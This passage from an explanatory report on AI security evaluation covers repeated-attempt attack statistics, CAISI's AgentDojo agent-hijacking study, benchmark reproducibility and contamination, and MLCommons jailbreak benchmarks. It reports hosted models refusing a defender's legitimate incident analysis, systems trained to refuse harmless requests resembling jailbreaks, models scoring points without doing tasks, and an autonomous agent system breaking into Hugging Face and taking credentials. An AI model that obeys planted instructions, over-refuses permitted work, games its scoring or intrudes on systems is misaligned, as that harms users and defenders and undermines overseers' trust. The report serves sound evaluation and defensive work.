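The formula flattens out as p rises, so when scenarios differ in difficulty, applying it to the average p gives a higher figure than applying it to each scenario and then averaging. The higher figure overstates the danger, sometimes by a lot. Evaluators can avoid this by making repeated attempts at each scenario and counting the scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

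Some published comparisons between attack methods set one method's success rate over many attempts against another's success rate in a single attempt. Huang and colleagues reported that their method succeeded 89% of the time against a Llama 2 model and an older method only 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new method had 392 attempts per prompt while the older one had a single attempt. Even a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

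They also repeated part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models. At most settings, about 20% of single attempts succeeded, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose as the models' replies became more random. The extra randomness gave a small chance of success to many prompts that previously had essentially none. A tester who reported only the single-attempt average would have missed this increase.

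### The AgentDojo study

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports a January 2025 study by CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, that ran into several of these problems. The study tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. That model is now old, so the percentages are of historical interest, but the method is still instructive.

The institute used AgentDojo, a benchmark from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates an agent working in four settings: an office workspace, travel booking, the chat program Slack, and banking. Each scenario pairs a user's legitimate task with a planted malicious one, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

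Staff at the U.S. AI Safety Institute first spent several days repairing and extending the AgentDojo benchmark. According to *AgentDojo-Inspect* (2025), they forked it, fixed bugs, removed some poor tasks and connected it to Inspect. Most of the bug fixes went back into the upstream project. They also added malicious tasks that AgentDojo had lacked, including running an untrusted program on the user's computer, stealing large amounts of data and sending personalised phishing emails. The agent often carried out these new tasks.

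The upgraded Sonnet was much more robust than its predecessor against the attacks that came with AgentDojo, and the strongest of those attacks succeeded only 11% of the time. The institute and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the workspace tasks and tested them on others, so an attack couldn't succeed merely by fitting the tasks it was developed on. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which they weren't designed for.

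The two percentages differ because they apply to different threat models. The 11% is for an attacker who reuses known attacks, and the 81% is for one who has studied this particular model and uses what testers call adaptive attacks. A buyer who saw only the 11% would have an accurate figure, but only for the less dangerous attacker.

Averages also hid differences in how likely attacks were to succeed and how much harm they would do. The mean success rate across five malicious tasks was 57%, but the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. Large data thefts succeeded less often than average but would harm the victim far more than a stray email. Running a malicious program was likely to succeed, and it was also severe because it could enable further attacks.

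CAISI then tried each attack 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The formula for equally difficult scenarios would have predicted almost 100%, so the scenarios must have differed widely in difficulty.

Newer agents still appear to behave inconsistently, though the evidence comes from tests without an attacker. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness to small changes and the ability to predict one's own failures, improved only marginally. The researchers used a limited set of benchmarks and call the findings preliminary. If agents are also inconsistent in resisting hijacking, a persistent attacker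 benefits, because an email that the agent ignored once may work on a later attempt.

### Would another laboratory get the same result?

Metrologists test reproducibility by having several laboratories measure the same object. Governments have started to do something similar for AI through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

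An early joint exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third, which the network published in July 2025, tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from every member except the US, and describes the purpose as learning how to test agents, with the scores secondary.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The participants gave two unnamed agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, drawing on AgentDojo and other public benchmarks. One agent passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other between 14% and 35%. Each figure comes from a single run. The first agent's average pass rate was 46%. If the 156 tasks were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that rate in one language would be about 38% to 54%, so many of the differences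 between languages could be due to chance.

Some of the failures weren't security failures. An agent failed if it ignored a planted instruction but also refused the user's legitimate request. In one group of harmless tasks, it failed if it couldn't operate the software. This scoring is defensible as a test of whether an agent is fit for use, but subtracting the pass rate from 100% doesn't give an attack success rate.

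Deciding whether an agent had passed was also difficult. Two models were used as judges. One disagreed with human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The models were usually more lenient than the humans. In one task, someone asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the models classified the request as harmless. The humans also disagreed among themselves, for instance over whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without anonymizing the details first.

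In the cybersecurity part, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two models on the same hacking puzzles, 40 from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from Intercode. All three institutes agreed to start from the same configuration, with ten attempts per puzzle, and then each varied different settings. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect, and the choice of benchmark had the largest. On about half the Intercode puzzles (49% for one model and 57% for the other), the models succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, which suggests that a laboratory with a fixed budget should run more puzzles and fewer repeats.

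This was useful preparation for comparing laboratories, but it did not compare them. The shared configuration helped the institutes work in the same way. Measuring how much results vary between laboratories would require several of them to run the same test separately and publish the spread of their results.

Written guidance is developing faster. In January 2026, CAISI published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on it until the end of March. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The Princeton researchers welcomed it but objected that it treated repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They wanted repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because a single run can't show whether an agent always fails the same tasks or fails at random,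 and only consistent failures can be fixed one by one.

The network announced a preliminary consensus in February 2026 and issued its best-practice document, which builds on the American draft, in July. Evaluators should define what they are measuring before they start, report uncertainty, keep complete logs, and record the model version, the hosting provider and every setting. If they adjust their prompts to get a model's best performance, they should do so on one set of items and report results from another, as the AgentDojo red team did.

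The document, the governments' most detailed shared guidance, leaves six kinds of evaluation out of its scope, including red teaming and tests of agents. It says that many of its practices apply to agents anyway and refers readers to other guides. The company with the email assistant wants to red-team an agent, which is out of scope both as red teaming and as a test of an agent.

### Can a score measure security at all?

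The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) rejects the idea that a benchmark can measure security. Schneier (2026), in *On AI Security*, reproduced the report's summary and called it a good report. The report's main argument is that security is an emergent property, which belongs to a whole system and can't be determined from its parts. An assistant that attackers hijack 10% of the time may lose no files if a permission rule stops it from sending attachments outside the company, while one that they hijack 1% of the time could be disastrous if it has access to the payroll.

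The institute adds that a model which performs well on security tasks isn't necessarily secure. For example, the hacking puzzles in the joint exercise measure how well an agent attacks other systems, not how well it resists attack. The institute also cites research from Berkeley in which eight prominent agent benchmarks could be exploited for near-perfect scores without completing a single task.

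It favours the approach taken in software security, where practitioners moved over about 30 years from attacking finished programs to analysing their code and design, and then to comparing companies' security practices. The Building Security In Maturity Model, for example, is used to assess a company's practices instead of scoring its products.

The argument rules out a single number that certifies an AI system as secure, but attack success rates can still rank defences against stated attacks. Suppose the company tests two filters by sending its assistant the same 200 distinct hostile emails with each, and 20 succeed with the first filter and eight with the second. The difference is six percentage points, with an interval of roughly one to eleven. If the scoring is equally accurate in both cases, the company has a good reason to choose the second filter, at least against emails like these.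 It can also test the complete assistant rather than the model alone, by attacking it with its filter and permission rules in place and counting the files that leak.

The ranking may not hold against an attacker who studies the second filter, and the upgraded Sonnet's good results against old attacks are a reason for caution. The company would therefore need to repeat the comparison with attacks written for each filter. Reviewing its working practices wouldn't replace this test, because a careful company can still build an assistant that obeys instructions in a stranger's email. Researchers found the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot by attacking it, and one successful attack was enough to prove it existed.

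## What does it add that anyone can inspect and modify the tools?

Researchers found the flaw even though Microsoft doesn't let outsiders read Copilot's code. People can therefore find faults in a product they can't inspect, but they can't repair them, so Copilot's customers had to wait for Microsoft's fix.

The company with the email assistant can do more with an open tool like garak. Its engineers can read a detector, notice that it recognises only one wording of a leaked contract, and fix it. They can also adapt the detector to look for the company's own customer numbers, which no outside developer would think of including, and run the tool on their own machines against an unreleased product without asking the supplier's permission. An auditor who doubts the result can install the same version and repeat the test.

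A tool can offer some of these benefits without the others. If code is source-available but its licence rules out commercial use, people can look for faults in it but a company can't build on it. Open weights let a company run and retrain a model for as long as it likes, but nobody can find faults by reading billions of numbers the way an engineer can by reading a detector's code. With a hosted model, outsiders can repeat a test only while the supplier keeps the same version running.

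### Repeating someone else's test

Researchers often publish a benchmark with the code they used to run it, then stop maintaining the code. Contributors to Inspect Evals, a shared repository, rewrite published benchmarks so that they all run on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's harness. One of these benchmarks tests whether an outsider can hijack an agent in a simulated workspace or travel-booking app.

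The institute created the repository with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and the Vector Institute in Canada. Allaire's launch post, *Announcing Inspect Evals*, described dozens of evaluations. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) reports more than 70 by mid-2025, and Inspect Evals' *About the Register* reports more than 120 in 2026. These contain over 200 separate tasks, which presumably explains the figure of more than 200 evaluations on the Inspect package page.

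Volunteers did much of the rewriting. Abbas and colleagues organised them into groups that ran for five weeks, each with five to ten engineers and a project manager. A volunteer first wrote a plan covering the test's scope, its scoring and how to verify the results, and the manager and another volunteer reviewed it. The same reviewers later read the draft code, and volunteers tested each other's work in pairs on part of the data. The project also requires someone to read the logs and confirm that a leading model or a human can complete the tasks, because a broken tool inside the test could make a good model look weak.

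The contributors then run a leading model on the new version and compare its score with the published one. If the scores differ by more than 5%, someone has to investigate. Contributors run the whole benchmark when they can afford to, but they often use a random subset that costs at most $100 or covers 10 to 20% of the data.

A subset this small can't reliably detect a difference of five percentage points. Suppose a paper reports 50% accuracy on a large benchmark that costs $1 per question, and the volunteer can afford 100 questions. Even if the new version has no errors, its score will differ from the published one by more than five points about a quarter of the time. A version with a real error of four points will still pass more often than not. The volunteer would need nearly 400 questions to keep chance differences within five points 95% of the time. The check is good at catching large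 mistakes, such as a scorer that marks every answer wrong. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that small samples add noise and can miss rare but important cases.

Differences of more than 5% were fairly common because papers often left out the exact settings. Some didn't give the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, or the endpoint, meaning the address and version of the service used. A volunteer who gets a different score then can't tell whether the new code is wrong or the original researchers used different settings. Randomness alone can change a security result, as Chouldechova and colleagues found with Llama 2.

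Open code makes the settings in the new version visible, so the next laboratory can start from them, though it can't recover a setting that nobody wrote down. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* also asks for a published result from at least one leading model, because without one there is nothing to compare the new version with.

Publishing the result for every item also lets other people do better statistics. The earlier comparison of two email filters, which let through 20 and eight of 200 hostile emails, gave an interval of roughly one to eleven percentage points for the difference. That calculation treats the two results as independent, but both filters received the same emails. In a paired analysis, the analyst takes the difference dᵢ between the two filters on each email and calculates the standard error as

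SD(d)/√N,

where SD(d) is the standard deviation of those differences and N is the number of emails. If the eight emails that beat the second filter had all beaten the first one too, the interval would narrow to roughly three to nine points. Someone who has only the two averages can't do this calculation.

### When the shared copy changes or is wrong

Mistakes in a repository that many laboratories use can spread to all of them. Abbas and colleagues list this among the risks of their project. If two institutes run the same faulty scorer, they will get matching results that look like confirmation. Independently rewriting the test is a stronger check, but it takes much more work than downloading the existing one.

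Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a funding appeal from September 2025, describes complaints from staff at the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI. Users didn't fully trust the implementations, so they repeated the quality checks themselves, which used up much of the effort that sharing should have saved. Some tests crashed. Others failed silently, for example because a tool was badly configured or a model had found a way to score points without doing the task. A new version of a Hugging Face library stopped some evaluations from working. Arcadia Impact was asking for money to fix these problems, which gave it a reason to emphasise them, but it is unlikely to have invented complaints about its own product.

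Fixing a test can make its old and new scores incomparable. Under Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, each task has a version made up of a number and a letter, and the number goes up when a change could affect comparisons. In February 2026, for example, MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, went from version 3 to version 4. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* lists the changes. One of them raised a time limit to six minutes, so a model that scores better on version 4 may only have had more time.

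Some tests depend on data that their maintainers don't control. The repository includes a test based on 12,500 competition maths problems, but the dataset went offline after The Art of Problem Solving, a maths education company, sent a copyright notice. Anyone can still read the test's code, but newcomers can't get the questions from the original source.

On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Authors now keep each evaluation in their own repository and submit a short file that points to it. According to the project, checking every submission thoroughly had created too much friction and couldn't keep up with the project's growth. Most checks on new entries now inform users about quality but don't block a listing, so users have to judge more for themselves.

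### Adapting a tool

The US institute's work on AgentDojo depended on being free to change the benchmark. CAISI later also made its own version of Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles. Arcadia Impact quotes a member of the UK institute's staff as saying that CAISI based this version on the public copy in Inspect Evals.

The email company would have to adapt almost any public hijacking test, because a general benchmark doesn't specify which of the company's files are confidential or which outside addresses belong to its accountants. If the test is open, the company's engineers can write those rules into the scorer themselves. Otherwise they would have to ask the supplier, who might have thousands of other customers and little interest in making changes for one of them.

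A test can be hard to change even when anyone is allowed to change it. Users told Arcadia Impact that they often had to edit the source code to alter a scorer or the isolated environment in which an agent runs, and that this caused reliability problems. Adaptation also makes results harder to compare. If a company rewrites the scoring rule, its result of 10% no longer means the same as another company's, so it should also run the original version if it wants to compare the two.

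### Running a model without permission

In July 2026, the model-hosting company Hugging Face discovered that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The system had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, such as the keys programs use to log in to other services. OpenAI later said the system was a combination of its own models, but Hugging Face didn't know this when it began to investigate.

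Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the defence. The company's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort through security alerts, flagged the intrusion. To work out what the intruder had done, staff then wanted AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct their order, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys.

They first tried leading commercial models through the suppliers' online services. The work required submitting large amounts of real attack material, and the suppliers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work".

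Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The staff finished in hours an analysis that they say would usually take days. Neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in the log left the company's systems. According to Forlini, the intruder took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The log was tedious to read partly because the few actions that mattered were hidden among thousands of others.

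In its written disclosure, Hugging Face credits GLM 5.2 only with analysing the log. It gives no error rate for that analysis, so outsiders can't judge how much the model missed. Newspapers, however, credited the model with stopping the intruder. In Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face says the company used GLM 5.2 to contain the attack very quickly, and that the hosted models had also been slower and more expensive.

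Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said of the episode that "open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model to battle*). His business depends on open models, and he has opposed US restrictions on them. The disclosure is more cautious, advising defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before an incident, and adding that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

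Few organisations could have done the same at short notice. Forkast reports that GLM 5.2 has 744 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would take 744 gigabytes of memory, while an ordinary laptop has perhaps 16. The email company could rent suitable machines, but then its data would leave its own systems and it would depend on the machines' owner. The company might do better to prepare a smaller model in advance and test how well it reads logs.

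Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2 without the supplier's permission, but its disclosure doesn't mention retraining or otherwise changing the model. The episode is therefore good evidence for the value of independence from a supplier, but it provides little evidence about the value of being able to modify a model.

### Would verified access have been enough?

Some suppliers relax their safeguards for defenders whose identity and purpose they have checked. Hugging Face might have avoided many of the refusals if it had arranged such access before the attack. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme after the attack, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost of US guardrails*.

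Anthropic's programme at the time would have only partly solved the problem. *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* described it as free and covering Opus and Sonnet, so approval would not have helped with Fable. Customers also had to let Anthropic retain their data. Hugging Face would have had to send out a log full of live credentials, which it avoided by running GLM 5.2 itself.

The terms have since changed. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards* now lists incident response and malware analysis among the uses open to approved defenders, and the scheme includes its Mythos models. A company that enrols today could probably get a log like Hugging Face's analysed, perhaps by a better model than GLM 5.2. Enrolling may well be the more practical choice for the email company, which has no powerful machines and few security staff.

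With verified access, a defender still depends on the supplier, who can refuse an application, change the terms or have an outage during an attack. The supplier may also have a stake in the incident. If Hugging Face had used an OpenAI model for the analysis, it would have unknowingly handed the evidence to the company whose models had broken in. Verified access may be enough for a defender whose only problem is refusals, but one who needs to keep evidence private or work without the supplier needs a model that runs on its own machines.

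### Do many eyes make software safe?

People who can read a test can find out why it gives wrong scores. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes research on faulty benchmarks, which can promote weak models and penalise better ones. *Every Benchmark is Broken*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes its author's quick audit of a widely used benchmark. The post suggests releasing a corrected version with the same tasks, so that developers would need to rerun their models only on the changed items.

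Supporters of open source often go further and claim that public code is safer because so many people can check it. The programmer Eric Raymond gave this idea its best-known form in his essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997): "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The chance of finding a flaw depends on how many people actually review the code, and a project with a million users may have only two reviewers. If each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of noticing a certain flaw, two reviewers have a 19% chance of finding it between them, while 20 reviewers have an 88% chance.

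Studies that compare open and closed software don't show a clear advantage for either. *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) examined the published vulnerabilities of 17 widely used packages, including browsers, operating systems and office software. It found no significant difference in how severe the flaws were, and how well developers fixed them depended more on the vendor than on whether the code was open. But *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan et al., 2010) found that open-source vendors released fixes faster.

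Both studies rely on flaws that somebody found and reported. A project with many reported flaws may have bad code or good reviewers. Makers of closed products can also find and fix flaws without telling anyone. These comparisons are better evidence about how vendors respond to known flaws than about how many flaws remain.

Code that more people work on may even have more flaws. In *Secure Open Source Collaboration*, Meneely and Williams (2009) studied one commercial distributor's version of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to contain a known vulnerability as files that fewer had changed. This doesn't show that the extra developers caused the flaws, since complicated files may simply attract more developers. But people can edit a file without reviewing all of it, so a long list of contributors doesn't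 mean that anyone has checked the whole.

Sustained review seems to help, though slowly. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) followed OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers are known for auditing their code, for seven and a half years. People reported fewer and fewer flaws in the code that was already there at the start of that period, but the median flaw in that code survived for at least 2.6 years.

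Heartbleed is the standard example of a serious flaw in public code that hardly anyone reviewed. It was in OpenSSL, a free library that a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt their traffic. At the end of 2011, a developer contributed a feature that lets one computer check that another is still connected by sending it a short message to repeat. The code did not verify that the message was as long as the sender stated. If the sender overstated the length, the other computer filled the rest of its reply with whatever was next in its memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

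One member of the OpenSSL team reviewed the contribution and missed the error. The error went out with a release in March 2012 and remained in the code, which anyone could read, until April 2014. Around half a million websites were vulnerable when the news broke. OpenSSL had only one full-time developer at the time and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Most of the companies that relied on it presumably assumed that somebody else was checking the code.

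Openness still helped in the end, though for two years nobody found the flaw even though anyone could read the code. Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, found it while reading OpenSSL's public code line by line, without needing permission. Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it independently at about the same time while testing its own security software. Afterwards, developers at OpenBSD and Google separately forked OpenSSL, also without needing permission, and removed code they didn't trust.

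AI security tools have far fewer users than OpenSSL, and they also have few reviewers. In September 2025, before donors provided more money, Arcadia Impact expected its budget to pay for the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff to maintain more than 90 evaluations. That is an average of about half an hour a week for each evaluation, including time spent answering users. AI systems may soon do much of the reading, and the contribution guide already describes an automated first review of each proposed change. But someone still has to decide whether a reported fault is real and whether the proposed fix improves the test.

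This may be why the maintainers have restricted whose changes they will consider. According to the package page for Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), only contributors they have approved in advance may now propose changes to the code. Everyone else can report a fault and send logs that show it. The email company can still read the hijacking test, find a mistake in the scorer and correct its own copy the same afternoon, but other users will get the correction only when a maintainer has time to look at it.

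## Can a benchmark be public and still measure anything?

When a hijacking test is public, the email company can correct it, but AI developers can also train on it. A developer who has seen all hundred mock inboxes can teach its assistant to ignore those particular messages, and the assistant's score is then weak evidence of how it handles other messages. A public benchmark can still measure something, but usually only for a while. It loses value through saturation, contamination and optimisation for the score.

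### How a test wears out

A benchmark is saturated when nearly every system passes it. If ten assistants each resist 99 or 100 of the hundred hostile emails, the test no longer helps a buyer choose between them, even though nobody has cheated. Saturation can happen quickly. Esposito and Zhang cite SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks on which AI systems overtook humans within 18 months of its release.

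Contamination means that test items, or close variants of them, are in a model's training data. It's often accidental, because developers collect text from much of the public web, which includes benchmarks. If a model remembers the answer to a maths problem, a correct answer doesn't show that it can do maths. Security is less clear-cut, because an assistant that has learned to ignore a known hostile email is safer from that email, which attackers may well reuse. The score becomes misleading when people take it as evidence about new attacks. In CAISI's AgentDojo study, new attacks succeeded far more often than known ones, though nobody showed that contamination was the reason.

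A developer can also optimise for the score without seeing any of the test items. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer may train a system to refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards), including harmless requests. Similarly, an email filter that blocked every message containing the word "instructions" might do well on a hijacking test but also block a lot of the company's ordinary email.

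Even choosing which result to publish can inflate a score. Suppose a supplier has ten versions of an assistant, each with a true attack success rate of 10%, and tests each version with 200 attacks. By chance alone, the lowest of the ten measured rates will be about 7% on average. If the supplier publishes only that result, the assistant will look more secure than it is.

### One item through the formula

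Esposito and Zhang combine these effects in a formula for how well a test item tells leading systems apart:

discrimination = φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure).

The function φ is highest when the item's difficulty matches the capability of the leading systems, and falls as the item becomes too easy or too hard. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the item has become through contamination or developers optimising for the test.

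The paper specifies only that φ has a single peak. One natural choice is 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a leading system passes the item. This equals 1 when p is 50% and 0 when the system is certain to pass or certain to fail. The value of p can be calculated from log(p/(1 − p)) = capability − difficulty, as in NIST's statistical model.

In an example with invented numbers, a hostile email has a difficulty of 2 and the leading assistants improve by two units a year.

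| | Capability | Chance of resisting (p) | φ | Exposure | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| After one year | 4 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.3 | 0.29 |
| After two years | 6 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.6 | 0.03 |

If the owner had kept this email secret, its discrimination would have been 0.42 after one year and 0.07 after two. Secrecy would have helped in the first year, but by the second the email was too easy to be of much use, whether secret or public.

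Adding up the discrimination of all the items, weighted by importance, gives the benchmark's validity, B. In the model, a system's score is

score = true quality + bias + noise/B,

so halving B doubles the noise. Contamination can also add bias, for example when one developer has trained on the test and its rival hasn't. The scores may then be far apart even if the systems are equally good, and adding more items with the same exposure won't fix that.

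The formula leaves out whether the item is correct. If a maths problem has the wrong answer in its key, every system that solves it properly will be marked wrong, and the problem will look very hard. Suppose errors make 5% of a benchmark's items impossible. A system that solves 90% of the sound items will fail 14.5% of the benchmark, and about a third of those failures will come from the errors. Once it solves 99% of the sound items, that share rises to 84%. Esposito and Zhang argue that the hardest items carry most of the useful information about leading systems, but faulty items are concentrated among them too.

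### SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath

SWE-bench Verified is a public benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A system has to write a fix for each problem, and the benchmark runs tests on the fix. It is called "Verified" because human programmers had earlier screened the problems for fairness.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). OpenAI examined the 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now rates the benchmark "Flawed" on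 its page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

Those 82 problems are 16% of the benchmark. Even if the other 362 are faultless, a system could score above about 84% only by passing some of the flawed tests, perhaps because its solution happened to fit them or because it had memorized the original fix. A higher score at the top of the leaderboard could be a sign of contamination.

FrontierMath is a set of advanced maths problems that Epoch AI keeps largely private. When its hardest part, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the problems. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The revision addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 and then solved the one problem still unsolved by any AI system.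 Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

These error rates don't show that private benchmarks are worse. OpenAI audited only the problems that models tended to fail, whereas Epoch's figure covers the whole of FrontierMath, and research-level maths is hard to check. But the two designs gave outsiders very different opportunities to find mistakes. OpenAI didn't need permission to audit SWE-bench Verified, and anyone who suspects OpenAI of discrediting a test on which its rivals did well can read the same problems. Developers can read them too, and because their training data is private, outsiders mostly can't tell how the benchmark has affected their models.

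Keeping most of FrontierMath's problems private limited their exposure, but it also kept mathematicians outside Epoch from checking them. People compared systems for months on a set in which two-fifths of the problems needed correcting. Even with privacy, the corrected Tier 4 was saturated after only about three months.

### AILuminate: half public, half private

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests whether chat systems give harmful answers in 12 categories such as violent crime and privacy. For each language, it has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for the official test. Outsiders can read the practice prompts to see what the test is like, and developers can practise on them without seeing the prompts that determine their grade.

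Most of the grades are relative. A system gets "Good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating answers as a reference system, so its grade can change when the reference does. Only "Excellent" has a fixed threshold, under 0.1% violating answers.

MLCommons also has a benchmark for jailbreaks. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe a draft, version 0.5, which uses 1,200 of the public practice prompts. It first puts each prompt to a system in its ordinary form, then rewrites the prompt using known jailbreak techniques and tries again. The same language model judges both sets of answers. The headline result is the Resilience Gap:

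safe answers to ordinary prompts − safe answers to attacked prompts,

with both expressed as percentages. This version published the questions and hid the attacks. MLCommons won't even name the papers that the attacks came from, both to protect the test and to avoid helping people misuse them.

In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, the average share of safe answers across 39 open-weight systems fell from 79.89% to 60.07% under attack. Every system scored worse, and 35 received a lower grade. The paper identifies the systems only by number, so a buyer can't use the results to choose one.

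The gap also depends on the mix of attacks. Goel and colleagues found that two techniques had a large effect and one had almost none. The benchmark gives every technique equal weight, so adding weak attacks would make all the systems look more resilient. Outsiders can't see which attacks are in the mix.

The judge is a bigger problem. The researchers tested it on human-checked examples they had altered with the attack techniques. It passed 17.1% of violating answers as safe and flagged 29.7% of safe answers as violating. If it had the same error rates on ordinary prompts, it would have flagged at least 29.7% of the answers, but it flagged only about 20%. So either it raised fewer false alarms on ordinary prompts, or the human-checked examples were unusually hard to judge.

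In an extreme case, the difference in false alarms could produce the whole 20-point gap. Suppose the judge catches 82.9% of violating answers in both conditions but wrongly flags 5% of safe answers to ordinary prompts and 30% of safe answers to attacked ones. The gap would then appear even if the systems gave violating answers equally often in both conditions, about 19% of the time. The attacks probably did weaken many systems, but using the same judge for both conditions doesn't guarantee that its errors cancel out. MLCommons itself describes the error rates as unsuitable for high-stakes decisions.

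In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) released version 0.7, a method for classifying attacks rather than a new benchmark. It addressed the problem that organisations often test with informal collections of attacks and so measure different things.

Version 1.0 followed in October. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight systems with 264 prompts and reported results for 11 attack techniques. A group of language models calibrated against human ratings judged the answers. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. The systems, prompts, attacks and judge all changed after version 0.5, so comparing the two versions doesn't show that systems have become more resilient.

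Even within version 1.0, the average describes few of the systems well. The three smaller systems had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged roughly zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Those three may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the altered prompts or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. Language-model judges in the study also tended to label safe answers as unsafe, which supports the concern about version 0.5's judge.

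Cisco (2026) argues that AILuminate and other widely used benchmarks understate the risk from attackers who keep trying, because they test only a single turn, meaning one prompt and one answer. Cisco sells AI security products and runs its own leaderboard, so it has a commercial interest in this criticism. The criticism is still sound, because in a longer conversation an attacker can see why one attempt failed and adjust the next. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that AILuminate version 1.0 doesn't cover multi-turn conversations or agents that use tools. The email company would need a different test, because even a perfect score on AILuminate wouldn't show whether its assistant obeys instructions hidden in a stranger's message.

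### When private items make a score less useful

Dave and colleagues simulated what happens when benchmarks become private. Their market has six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, news media, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers. During the 40 simulated months, the developers decide what to invest in, the evaluator publishes scores on up to 13 benchmarks, and consumers and funders respond. Language models make the decisions for the developers, regulator and funders in some runs, and fixed rules make them in others.

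In the simulation, each developer has a true level of ability in six areas: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. Each benchmark has a score–satisfaction gap, which is the published score minus the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs best match that benchmark. A positive gap means the score overstates what those consumers get.

In the language-model runs, moving from fully public to fully private benchmarks narrowed the gap on ten of the 13 and widened it on the three covering instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. In the runs with fixed rules, the gap narrowed on nine and widened on those three and adversarial robustness, the closest of the 13 to AI security, though the change there was small.

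The gap can widen when private items test a different mix of abilities from the public ones. Suppose the public version of a clinical test weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%, and a developer's system scores 50 on knowledge and 70 on reasoning. Its public score is 57. If the private items weight the two equally, the same system scores 60 on them, but the doctors who use it are no better off.

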